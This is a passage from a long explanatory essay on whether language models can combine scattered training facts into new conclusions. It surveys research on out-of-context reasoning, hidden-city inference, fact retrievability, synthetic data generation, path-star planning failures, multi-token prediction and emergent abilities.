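A two-hop question combines two facts that are each stated outright in some training document. Training documents can also imply a conclusion through thousands of hints that individually reveal little. Researchers can test whether a model picks up such a conclusion by fine-tuning it on the hints alone, then asking for the conclusion without including any hints in the prompt or letting the model write out steps. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses *out-of-context reasoning* for any case in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in its context.

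### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five cities identified only by code numbers. One document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts City 50337 somewhere on a ring around Sydney. A second distance, such as one from Santiago, narrows this to at most two places, and a third usually identifies the right one. City 50337 was Paris, but this wasn't stated in any document. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from Paris, so the model couldn't just name a nearby one. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance.

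A model can lower its next-token loss by working out the city. If each distance is a single token, a model that hasn't learned where City 50337 is might assign equal probability to every round hundred from 2,000 to 20,000 km, for a loss of about 5.2 nats. For a model that connects the code number with Paris and has learned where Paris is, only the random error remains, which leaves about five possible values and a loss of at most 1.6 nats. A model could also lower its loss by memorising each distance, but there were 500 known cities for each hidden one, and a single location accounts for all the distances.

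Each model trained once on about 5,000 documents per hidden city. The models then predicted the distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km, so they hadn't only memorised. When asked for a hidden city's name, they gave the right one 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. The fine-tuning documents never mentioned food, but the models could also pick a typical dish from five options, giving the right one a probability of 57% even when the other four came from neighbouring countries.

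The test was favourable because all five cities were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even if the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A bias towards frequently mentioned cities seems to have outweighed the evidence. This suggests that models may have trouble inferring new discoveries, which nobody has mentioned before.

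### Coins and functions

Another task required the model to combine many more hints. Each document reported a single flip of a coin, and the model had to learn how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. When asked to choose between the two, every fine-tuned model preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

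The models had therefore combined information from many documents, but they hadn't learned the correct probability. They predicted flips of the 80% coin as if it landed heads more than 90% of the time, which raises the loss. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the models' earlier chat training or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service may be responsible.

In a third task, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could then often write a function's definition, even for x + 883, which it is unlikely to have encountered often. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although it had trained only in the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the reversal curse didn't prevent this because the model could already invert simple arithmetic. But the results were erratic. The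 model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time and x + 5 practically never. When it had to apply one learned function to the output of another, without having trained on compositions involving either, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. When the model didn't write out its reasoning, this essentially failed for the cities and the coins. So the fine-tuned model seems to have made the inference during training, and probably doesn't work out the answer from recalled distances when asked about City 50337. Evans likewise suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases happens as the model learns to compress the data. Thousands of gradient steps that all depend on the same unknown can have much the same effect as an inference, even though no single step works out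 the consequences of a document.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to identify City 50337 as Paris from distances, but *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that it can fail to teach simple reversals and deductions. This is probably because identifying the city lowers the training loss, while learning the reversals and deductions may not. Connecting City 50337 with Paris makes every document about the city easier to predict. If a model trains only on "Ann's mother is Beth", learning to say whose mother Beth is doesn't make any training document easier to predict.

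### Finding a concept or learning a label

One commenter on the researchers' Alignment Forum post about *Connecting the Dots* doubted that any of this counted as reasoning. The commenter argued that a model can already discuss x − 176 if somebody types it into the prompt, so something inside the model must be able to represent that function. Fine-tuning then only has to strengthen the connection between the meaningless name and this representation, a little with each example. On this view, the model already had every other ability it needed before fine-tuning, including the ability to write the function down.

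Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for this account when they repeated some of the tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added weights, and found that these weights added almost the same list of numbers to the model's internal state each time, apart from its size and sign, even when the text was about the Battle of Trafalgar. Adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state is called *steering*. Training such a list directly, without fine-tuning, worked at least as well on the cities and functions tasks. The researchers suggest that the list steers the model towards a concept it already has, which the model can then use in all the usual ways.

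The results were less encouraging as a replication. When the researchers added weights to every layer, which is closer to ordinary training, the model showed almost no sign of having identified the cities or functions. It did much better when they changed only one well-chosen layer, such as layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 or layer 15 for Tokyo. They think this restriction probably keeps the model from overfitting. But they chose the layers by checking which gave the best answers, which can't be done for a conclusion nobody knows yet.

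One of Treutlein's team accepted much of the commenter's account but pointed out that models learned to predict the training examples far more reliably than they learned to describe the pattern behind them. In the functions task, a model's accuracy on inputs outside its training range was only weakly correlated (about 0.16) with how well it could define the function. One model could multiply by 1.75 quite well within that range, but when asked to define the function, it gave answers such as x × 2 and x × 3.5. This makes Beren's suspicion that models contain discoveries they don't express seem more plausible, though a model that can multiply by 1.75 hasn't discovered anything new.

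Identifying Paris from its distances counts as synthesis, but the model only had to select an answer from places it already knew. Finding a new treatment may require it to represent something that nobody has described. The commenter thought this would be no obstacle, because a model can easily handle new combinations such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate. Another commenter expected training to build further concepts out of the ones it had just learned, until models had many layers of ideas that appear in no text. The small gain from applying one learned function to another suggests this may be partly right, but it involves combining only two functions.

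### How a new fact reaches its implications

A model that learns John Doe lives in Tokyo should also change its answer about which language people speak in his city. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how this happens in OLMo-7b, an open model. They propose that some parts of the network store the new fact, and other parts, which fine-tuning hardly needs to change, look it up and process the result. One part recognises "John Doe" and passes this to the part that stores the fact. That part outputs a representation of Tokyo, which later layers turn into "Japanese".

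The new fact can also come second. A model that learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo should be able to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. To find out where the model stored its new facts, Feng and colleagues *froze* some of its layers, so that fine-tuning couldn't change them. They measured success by the right answer's average rank among the possible answers, where 0 is first place.

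| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Rank when the new fact comes first | Rank when the new fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.3 | 9.5 |

When either group of layers was frozen, the model still learned the new facts perfectly, but it could use them in only one of the two steps. This matches the tiny grokking models, in which a fact has to be in a later layer to serve as the second step. OLMo normally stored each fact in both groups of layers, although nothing in the fine-tuning indicated how the fact would be used. That may be why a pretrained model can combine a new fact with a familiar one, as Llama sometimes did with Nadia's favourite programming language.

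Feng and colleagues also propose an explanation of where the machinery comes from. Suppose a model has already stored where somebody lives when it is trained on a text that mentions the language of that person's city. It can lower its loss by memorising the new sentence or by learning to derive the language from the stored fact. The second gives it a method that will also work on other stored facts. If the implication comes before the fact in training, the model has nothing to derive the language from and can only memorise the sentence.

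They tested this by inventing a type of implication in which each city was assigned an animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence about 80 names, then taught it "dax" facts about new people and checked whether it could complete the matching "wug" sentences. It did much better when the first round of training had presented the facts before their implications, or mixed the two, than when all the implications had come first. The model learned its training sentences equally well in every order, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the difference. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models also did worse when the implications came first.

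The researchers also took the weight change from training on the implications and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different facts about the same people. The copy mostly gave the right implications of its own facts, and the average rank of these implications improved from 9.1 to 1.1. If the change had contained only memorised sentences, the copy should have repeated the old implications instead. The rank of the old implications also improved, from 8.6 to 3.3, so the model had memorised some of them.

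This is probably the best direct evidence that next-token training can teach a model to use what it has stored. Ordinary pretraining mixes documents together, so a model will often be trained on a fact before its implication. But the new people in the test were linked to the same cities as the people in training, so the model had already been trained to go from each city to its animal. Karmim's models, which had to combine facts about people who never appeared in a two-hop statement, failed. The effect also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step, and at some settings the model learned the facts but not how to use them. Even the models trained on the implications before the facts improved slightly, which Feng and colleagues can't explain.

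### What ordinary text supplies

People rarely write out the implications of obscure facts, but they often show how to work something out. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which pretraining documents most influenced a model's answers. The influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not to simple mathematical problems. Each factual question relied on different documents, while the same documents tended to help with many mathematical problems of the same type. These documents often showed a method, such as a formula or a piece of code. This supports the comparison with addition, at least for problems that already have standard methods.

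Another feature of ordinary text is that each document covers a small part of the world, and the parts overlap. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that this explains why it helps a model to write out intermediate steps. Suppose that some texts discuss mines and acidic rivers, and others discuss acidic rivers and fish, but none discusses mines and fish. A river below a mine is acidic 80% of the time, and fish are scarce in 90% of acidic rivers but in only 10% of the others. The chance that fish are scarce below a mine, if the mine affects them only through the acid, is then

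0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A model whose training data never mentions mines and fish together can't learn directly how often fish are scarce where there are mines. If half of all rivers are acidic, fish are scarce in 50% of rivers, and a model that answers at once may give something close to that. If it first writes down whether the river is acidic, and then whether fish are scarce, it uses only relationships that appear in its training data, and over many attempts 74% of its answers will be that fish are scarce. Prystawski and colleagues proved that such a gap between direct and step-by-step answers exists for a simple chain of variables. They also trained language models on small overlapping groups of variables, and found that intermediate steps helped when the groups matched the way the variables influenced one another.

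The two papers about tolvane overlap in the same way, because both discuss enzyme K. But something still has to make a model start from the disease and reason through the enzyme rather than through something else it could mention.

### Facts that a model can recall but not use

A model may store a fact in its weights but be unable to use it elsewhere. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions and answers about half of those people. When continuing a biography, a model got the first token of each fact right over 99% of the time. But it could answer almost none of the questions about the other half of the people, even though it had been trained on each biography 1,350 times.

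This is probably because the model had linked the facts to the text before them instead of to the person's name. Suppose that Ann's biography always gives her birthday, then her home town and then her employer, in the same words. The model can predict the employer from all the text before it, without connecting the employer to Ann's name. A question gives the name without that text, so the model can't retrieve the fact. If other versions of the biography put the employer directly after the name, the model has to predict the employer from the name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varying the biographies during pretraining made the facts easier to retrieve. Trying many settings for the later training on questions didn't help.

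*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a similar result mathematically for a very simple model. Fine-tuning can make stored facts retrievable without revisiting each one, provided it covers enough of the wordings used in pretraining. Suppose a certain kind of fact can be worded in 1,000 ways. If each fact appeared in only one wording during pretraining, fine-tuning on 100 facts covers at most 100 wordings. If each appeared in 20 wordings chosen at random, the same 100 facts cover about 87% of the 1,000. When coverage is too low, facts left out of fine-tuning remain stored, but the model can't retrieve them and may make up an answer.

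Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested which facts in real language models support new learning. They took something a model already knew, such as which continent each city is in, and assigned an animal to each continent. Without mentioning continents, they taught the model that in a certain novel the emblem of Paris is a crab and that of Tokyo is a zebra, then tested whether it would give Munich a crab as well. This task also requires inferring a hidden rule from scattered examples. The study covered eleven recent models and 70 kinds of fact.

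How well the models did depended strongly on the kind of fact. The best predictor was whether, before fine-tuning, a simple classifier could read the original answer from weighted sums of the numbers in the model's internal state. Mehri and Schütze call such facts *linearly readable*. Within each model, the correlation between readability and success was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the facts, how often their subjects, such as cities, appeared in pretraining text, and the size of the task.

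This might be part of the answer to Patel's puzzle, since a model can learn two sets of facts equally well but be able to build on only one of them. But the evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that making facts more readable would make them more useful. Fine-tuning also repeated the new facts 20 times, much more often than most facts are repeated in ordinary training.

### Writing the connections into the data

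If varied wording makes facts easier to use, developers can create that variety themselves without changing the next-token loss. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) found that repeatedly rephrasing a small collection of documents soon brought little further improvement. The paper introduced EntiGraph, which prompts a language model to write about how the things in the documents relate to one another.

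EntiGraph first prompts a language model to list the *entities* in the source text, such as people, places and concepts. It then prompts the model to describe how particular entities are related, in light of the source. A list of 30 entities contains 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If the model writes 500 tokens about each pair, it produces 217,500 tokens about a source that may be only a few pages long. Finally, the developers continue pretraining a model on all the text the first model wrote, using ordinary next-token prediction.

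In the main experiment, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also describes, GPT-4 turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million, 350 times as many. The researchers trained a model on this text and tested it on reading-comprehension questions about the sources. The training improved the model's accuracy 80% as much as having the documents at hand would have. That is impressive for a model working from memory, but the questions were about what the documents contain, so the result shows that the model learned existing material better, not that it drew new conclusions.

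The method could produce new conclusions given the right material. Suppose the entities came from both the neurology paper and the sheep paper. Harlow's disease and tolvane would be one of the pairs, and a competent model with both papers in its prompt would probably write that the drug might help these patients. A second model trained on this passage could then learn the link as easily as any other published fact. But the first model, not the second, would have made the connection, after a program had paired the disease with the drug.

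Two methods from 2025 give more of the work to the model. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues had a model devise its own ways to study a document, as a student might write a summary or make up a quiz, and then trained on the results. Their models learned considerably more facts than models trained on the documents alone. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues addressed Newman's complaint that finished text leaves out the work behind it. They asked a model to reconstruct the thoughts that might have led to a passage, then trained on both. This improved performance on mathematics more than training on the raw text did.

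Ruan and colleagues also showed that a model could improve by training on thoughts it had written, without help from a stronger model. The model writes several possible thoughts for a passage, and the procedure favours those that make the real passage more probable. For example, a thought about the clues in a detective novel is probably worth keeping if it makes the culprit's name easier to predict. Next-token prediction therefore partly fills the role of the critic in Gwern's loop. However, it can be used to evaluate only explanations of existing text, and the tolvane idea isn't one.

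All these methods rely on a step that ordinary pretraining lacks, in which a model first generates the text used for training. Next-token prediction can teach a synthesis that is already written down, and it may well have given the writing model the skill to produce it, but some other procedure is needed to select what to write about. The hidden-cities experiment didn't need one because thousands of documents all depended on the same unknown, and identifying it helped the model predict each of them. Finding a link between two obscure papers brings no such benefit. Listing pairs can make up for this in a small collection, where a model can write about them all, but everything a model has read contains hundreds of billions of pairs, the same problem as with the daydreaming loop.

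## Whether next-token training makes models short-sighted

People often decide how a passage will end before they write its beginning. Someone who makes up a riddle, for example, has to know the answer first, although the reader gets it last. Next-token training follows the reader's order. The model already has the whole question when it has to predict the answer, so it can learn to solve riddles without learning to invent them. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing, in which the model always predicts from the true earlier tokens, can keep a model from learning to plan. This matters for synthesis because a writer who connects two findings usually has the link in mind before mentioning either.

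### One hard step

The test case is the *path-star graph*, in which several paths lead out from one starting point and never meet. Each point is labelled with a random number. The prompt lists every link between neighbouring points in random order, then gives the start and a goal. The model has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

Suppose the two paths are 7 → 2 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 1 → 8, and the goal is 4. The right answer is 7, 2, 9, 4, which is easy to find by working backwards. The only link to 4 comes from 9, and the only link to 9 comes from 2, which is straight after the start. So the first step must be to 2.

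Under teacher forcing, a model can predict most of the answer without doing any of this. When it has to predict the 9, the training program has already supplied the 2, so the model only has to find the link that starts at 2. It can get the 4 from the 9 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's involuntary cues.

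The shortcut fails only at the first step, because two links start at 7. A model that guesses there has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token and almost none on the rest. To do better, it has to learn the whole chain of backward look-ups. Learning part of the chain doesn't help, since one wrong look-up leads to an arbitrary point. With ten candidate operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to try. The training text does contain the intermediate results of a backward search from 4, which are 9 and 2. But once the shortcut predicts those tokens, their loss is close to zero, so they no longer train the model to search backward.

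Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These results are for GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

| Paths | Points on each path, with the start | Next-token training | Teacherless training | Next-token training, answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
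| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary next-token training, the model did no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers gave it a random first step, it followed that path to the end almost every time, whether or not the path led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 paths, on which the models struggled to fit even the training data. Mamba, a model with a different architecture, failed in the same way, so the failure wasn't specific to transformers.

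*Teacherless training* removes the shortcut by replacing the earlier tokens of the answer with a meaningless placeholder, so the model must predict the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large then learned the points nearest the goal first and worked back to the start. However, models are hard to train this way. The method failed on the larger graphs and hardly worked for models trained from scratch. Reversing the answer was much more reliable, because each point then follows from the one before it, with no hard first step.

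So whether next-token training works here depends on the order in which the text presents the answer. Writing out the backward search before the path would also remove the difficulty, which fits Newman's complaint about finished text.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels cause the same problem. Suppose the hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to be a double agent who failed on purpose. The author had to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model trained on the novel can infer much of the revelation from the earlier chapters, so it may learn to treat the betrayal as an arbitrary event. They conjecture that such a model would write stories with random conflicts and contrived resolutions. They didn't test this conjecture or any very large model, and they say it's unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

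Arvid Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examined the path-star task. His later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), notes that this kind of transformer can represent a solution but leaves open whether it can learn one through teacher forcing, a question the chain rule doesn't settle either.

### A score for new connections

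A path-star question has one right answer, so it can't show whether a model has new ideas. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, designed tasks with a great many right answers, in which the model has to produce ones it hasn't met before. They score a model by

creativity = (different outputs that are coherent and absent from the training data) / (all outputs)

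An output is coherent if it obeys the rules of the task. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 break the rules and 600 copy training examples. If 50 of the remaining 200 are repeats, the score is 150/1,000, or 15%. A model scores zero if it only copies training examples or only produces outputs that break the rules.

In the *sibling discovery* task, a graph links each of several parents to its own set of children. Each training example names two children of the same parent and then the parent. The graph never appears in the prompt, so the model has to learn it from the examples, store it in its weights and use it to write new pairs of siblings, each followed by the right parent. Many riddles have the same structure as the training examples, such as the researchers' "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." So does the sentence "Harlow's disease and tolvane are linked by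 enzyme K", which names the enzyme last even though its author had to think of it first.

Suppose there are 100 parents with 50 children each. A learner that chooses the parent first only has to learn which children belong to each parent, which is 100 × 50 = 5,000 links. It can then pick any two of the chosen parent's children. A learner that predicts the second child directly from the first has to learn which children go together, and there are about 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 such pairs. With n children per parent, the second method needs about n times as much data.

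The main experiments used 5 parents with 500 children each, which makes 2,500 links and about 1.25 million pairs. The larger model trained on 50,000 examples, which is 20 times the number of links but about 4% of the pairs.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training leads to the wasteful method. The parent comes last, after both children, so the model can predict it without having planned anything. The model still learns which parent each child belongs to, and in principle it could use this to go from the first child to the parent, and from there to another child. But it would have to do this without writing the parent's name, which is latent composition, and Zhang and Chen found that scoring every token can erode that ability. The reversal curse may be a further obstacle, because the second step runs from parent to child, while the training text always puts the child first.

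The *triangle discovery* task is harder. The model trains on single links from a graph of 999 points and on some of the graph's triangles, which are sets of three points all linked to one another. It then has to find new triangles. The researchers compare this to discovering a feedback loop in an ecosystem or a contradiction in a body of law. Reordering the tokens doesn't help here, because no corner of a triangle comes before the others.

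Two further tasks involve no stored graph. In these, the model writes a shuffled list of links that form a single circle or line when put in order. An answer doesn't count as new if it only changes the names of the points, so the model has to find a new way to shuffle the links.

### Less copying

Nagarajan and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, using either next-token prediction alone or a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The mixture is a form of *multi-token prediction*, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. The mixture raised creativity scores on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks, even though the researchers had chosen a learning rate that favoured next-token training. The models trained only on next-token prediction lost points mostly by copying training examples, and the mixture greatly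 reduced copying.

The results for small models were less consistent. Adding teacherless training to a model with 86 million weights helped little or not at all. A *diffusion model* of about the same size, which starts with every token hidden and fills them in over many steps, scored up to five times as high as the model trained on next-token prediction. Diffusion models also differ from ordinary language models in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the training objective.

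Another result suggests that the explanation is incomplete. If the only problem were that the parent comes last, putting the parent first should solve it. That helped next-token training, but its score was still far below that of teacherless training on the original order. Teacherless training also improved when the parent came first, although it was supposed to learn the plan anyway. So next-token training must also encourage copying for some other reason, or teacherless training must discourage copying.

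The failure is also milder than the one on path-star graphs. Next-token models did learn to write new siblings, though inefficiently, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. With enough examples, even a model that needs to see every sibling pair will have seen most of them. More data would be little help with rarely mentioned facts, such as those about an enzyme that appears in only two papers.

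### Random letters before each example

Developers usually get varied outputs by drawing tokens at random, because a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer to the same prompt. Nagarajan and colleagues instead tried *seed-conditioning*, which puts a string of random letters in front of each training example. When they tested the model with new strings, it produced varied and often original answers, even if it always picked the most likely token.

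Without the random letters, Gemma 2B showed almost no creativity on these tasks, however randomly the researchers drew its tokens, because it kept returning to the same few outputs. The nearly fivefold gain from multi-token training was therefore measured on models that had the letters under both training methods. Longer strings of letters helped more. The letters increased the variety of the outputs but didn't reduce copying, so they seem to address a different problem than multi-token training does.

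Multi-token training does not seem to reduce copying just by making it harder for a model to memorise. When the researchers gave a multi-token model the exact letters that had come before a training example, it reproduced the example perfectly. The model had memorised its training data but could still write something new when the letters were unfamiliar.

The researchers don't know why meaningless letters help. They suggest that without the letters, a model has to process many possible ideas at once and average over them to get each token's probability. In the sibling task, the first token could be any of 2,500 children. Random letters might let the model select one parent at the start and then work out the rest. Gwern's daydreaming loop also begins with a random choice, but there a program draws the facts, while here the model uses the random letters to choose among things it has stored.

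Seed-conditioning has had only limited testing, and the experiments don't establish whether it would help with realistic text. It requires special training, and it didn't help the diffusion models. In the smaller transformers, its advantage on the discovery tasks depended on sampling only from the 50 most likely tokens, which is a common setting.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes an idea good. Every new pair of siblings counts equally, whereas most pairs of real facts yield no useful idea. Each new answer also follows a pattern that the model has practised thousands of times. The tasks can therefore represent the step from Harlow's disease to tolvane through a known enzyme, but not the invention of a new theory. Nagarajan and colleagues say that their tasks capture some of the computation that creativity needs, but not its social or cultural value.

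A more realistic test used GPT-2 models trained to summarise news articles. On one dataset, the larger models wrote slightly more varied summaries after multi-token training than after next-token training, at the same quality, but the difference wasn't always noticeable on the other dataset. Smaller models showed no such gain. Summarising is a weak test of originality because a good summary has to stay close to the article.

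### How later tokens shape earlier ones

Next-token training can teach a model to prepare for later tokens, because the loss on a later token also changes the computation on earlier ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) measured this effect in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

In one of their tasks, the first half of a sequence is random letters, and the second half repeats whichever letter most often followed an A in the first half. If C followed A three times and no other letter did so more than once, the second half is all Cs. To predict the second half, a model needs to record, at each letter in the first half, whether the previous letter was an A. This doesn't help it predict the next letter in the first half, which is random. Small transformers still learned to do it through ordinary next-token training, but they couldn't learn the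 task when the researchers blocked the gradient that runs from later predictions back to earlier positions.

Wilson Wu and colleagues introduced the term *pre-caching* for this kind of preparation in 2024. Rofin and colleagues describe a second way a model can come to compute something before it is useful. The model applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns because it helps at one point in a text will also run at others.

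Both effects appeared in a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. To predict the next legal move, the model needs to know the state of only some squares. It also tracked the others, though less accurately. Pre-caching and the shared weights both contributed to its knowledge of these other squares, while the immediate prediction made no measurable contribution.

Rofin and colleagues tested ordinary language by training tiny models on simple children's stories. Blocking the gradient from later tokens raised the loss substantially, from 2.53 to 3.29. The blocked models still learned grammar about as well as the others, so preparing for later tokens helped with something other than grammar.

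Next-token training can reward a model for preparing for a later token only if the true text before that token doesn't already make the preparation unnecessary. This is why the same objective teaches a model to take notes on random letters but not to find a path. In the letter task, the model can't predict the second half unless it has taken notes on the first, so the loss on the second half pushes it to take them. On a path-star graph, the training program supplies the previous point, and the model can look up the next one without a plan.

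### Plans and shared clues

Researchers can also sometimes read a future word from a model's internal state several tokens before it appears. This can happen without planning. After "The patient had a cough and", a model may represent that the text is about illness because this helps it predict "fever". The same information makes "doctor" likely in the next sentence, even though the model didn't compute it for that purpose. Wu and colleagues called this explanation the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

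Rofin and colleagues tested the two explanations on Gemma 2 2B. They removed thousands of internal features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features with unusually large effects on later tokens often had to do with code or other formal text, where a model has to remember, for example, which brackets are still open. They then trained a simple program to use the model's internal state to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The program tended to rely less on the features with the largest effects on later tokens than on the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such predictions depended on preparation.

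Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it is a good reason not to assume that a model planned every future word that can be read from its internal state. But the test covered one fairly small model and looked only a few tokens ahead. It also averaged over many kinds of text, so it could easily miss planning that happens only in passages that require it.

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a couplet, represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line. When they altered this representation, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to a different ending. This is better evidence of planning than being able to read a future word from the model's activations, because the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

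Claude isn't a base model, so the finding doesn't show that next-token prediction taught it to plan rhymes, though it could have. When the second line ends in "rabbit", a model that expects that ending can predict the earlier words in the line slightly better. Even a vague guess about the ending lowers the loss slightly, and a better guess lowers it further. On the path-star graph, the model can't improve gradually in this way, because a partly correct plan does no better than a random choice.

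Ordinary writing probably resembles the couplet more than the graph. Authors drop hints and choose early examples that suit their conclusions, so a model can improve its predictions by guessing where a text is going. This teaches it to recognise the plan behind someone else's opening, but it may get much less practice at choosing its own.

### Other objectives in large models

Developers already use multi-token prediction in some large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. The usual method adds extra output layers, each of which predicts a token further ahead. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, argue that this method doesn't predict far enough ahead. On path-star graphs with two paths, a small model that predicted one extra token failed, and four extra tokens weren't enough for the longer of the two path lengths they tried.

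*Future summary prediction* is a proposed training method in which the model predicts the next token and also a summary of what comes after it. The simplest summary is an unordered list of the words that will appear. Models trained with this summary solved both path-star tasks perfectly, because they could no longer do well by looking up one link at a time.

A list of future words can also contain a lot of noise. In a version of the sibling task that joins several unrelated families into one sequence, most future words have nothing to do with the current family. Using the list as a summary sped up learning only when there were few families. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same text backwards and used its internal state as the summary. This state should mostly keep whatever helps predict the current word, and training the forward model to match it sped up learning for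 every number of families they tried.

They then trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. In the mathematics and coding tests below, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | Next token only | One extra token | Summary from the backward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (reasoning) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (reasoning) | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
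| GSM8K (mathematics) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| MBPP (coding) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Mahajan and colleagues report gains of up to 5% on mathematics and coding. Their method does better than next-token training on coding, but hardly differs from it on mathematics. It scores about one point higher on MATH, which is within the margin of error, and about one point lower on GSM8K. Its larger gains in mathematics are over the model that predicts one extra token, which did worse than next-token training on both tests.

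The method also roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the backward model is as large as the forward one. The researchers think this is reasonable when developers are running out of text faster than computing power. But they didn't compare their model with a next-token model trained with the same total computation, which might have achieved some of the same gain.

Success on the toy tasks predicted these results poorly. The simple list of future words, which had solved the path-star graphs perfectly, lowered the ARC-Easy score to 66.2% when it covered the next 100 tokens. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction led on most tests at 3 billion weights, but fell ten points behind next-token training on ARC-Easy at 8 billion. If short-sightedness were the main limit on these models, training them to predict further ahead should have helped more consistently.

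All six tests check the model's answer to a set problem, and a model can do well on them without making a connection that nobody has written down. The summary model gained more from repeated attempts at the mathematics problems than the model with one extra token did, which suggests that its attempts were more varied. A test of originality comparable to the sibling task would have to check whether a model of this size, trained on ordinary text, makes new connections among things it has stored.

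## Whether synthesis emerges with scale

Many of the failures described so far occurred in models with a few million or a few billion weights, and larger models might not share them. Combining facts might slightly improve predictions in many passages, so training could reward it indirectly. A small model may lower its loss more by using its limited weights for common patterns, while a model with more weights and more text can learn both those patterns and how to combine facts. The ability would then appear only in larger models, even though the training objective was the same.

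If this argument is right, a large enough model will acquire the abilities that help prediction, but not necessarily others. The argument doesn't establish how large the model must be, so failures in small models can't refute it. Successes in large models support it only if they come from next-token prediction rather than from later training.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Many of their cases come from base models given only a few worked examples in the prompt. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU,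 a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, but some with 70 billion or more did much better.

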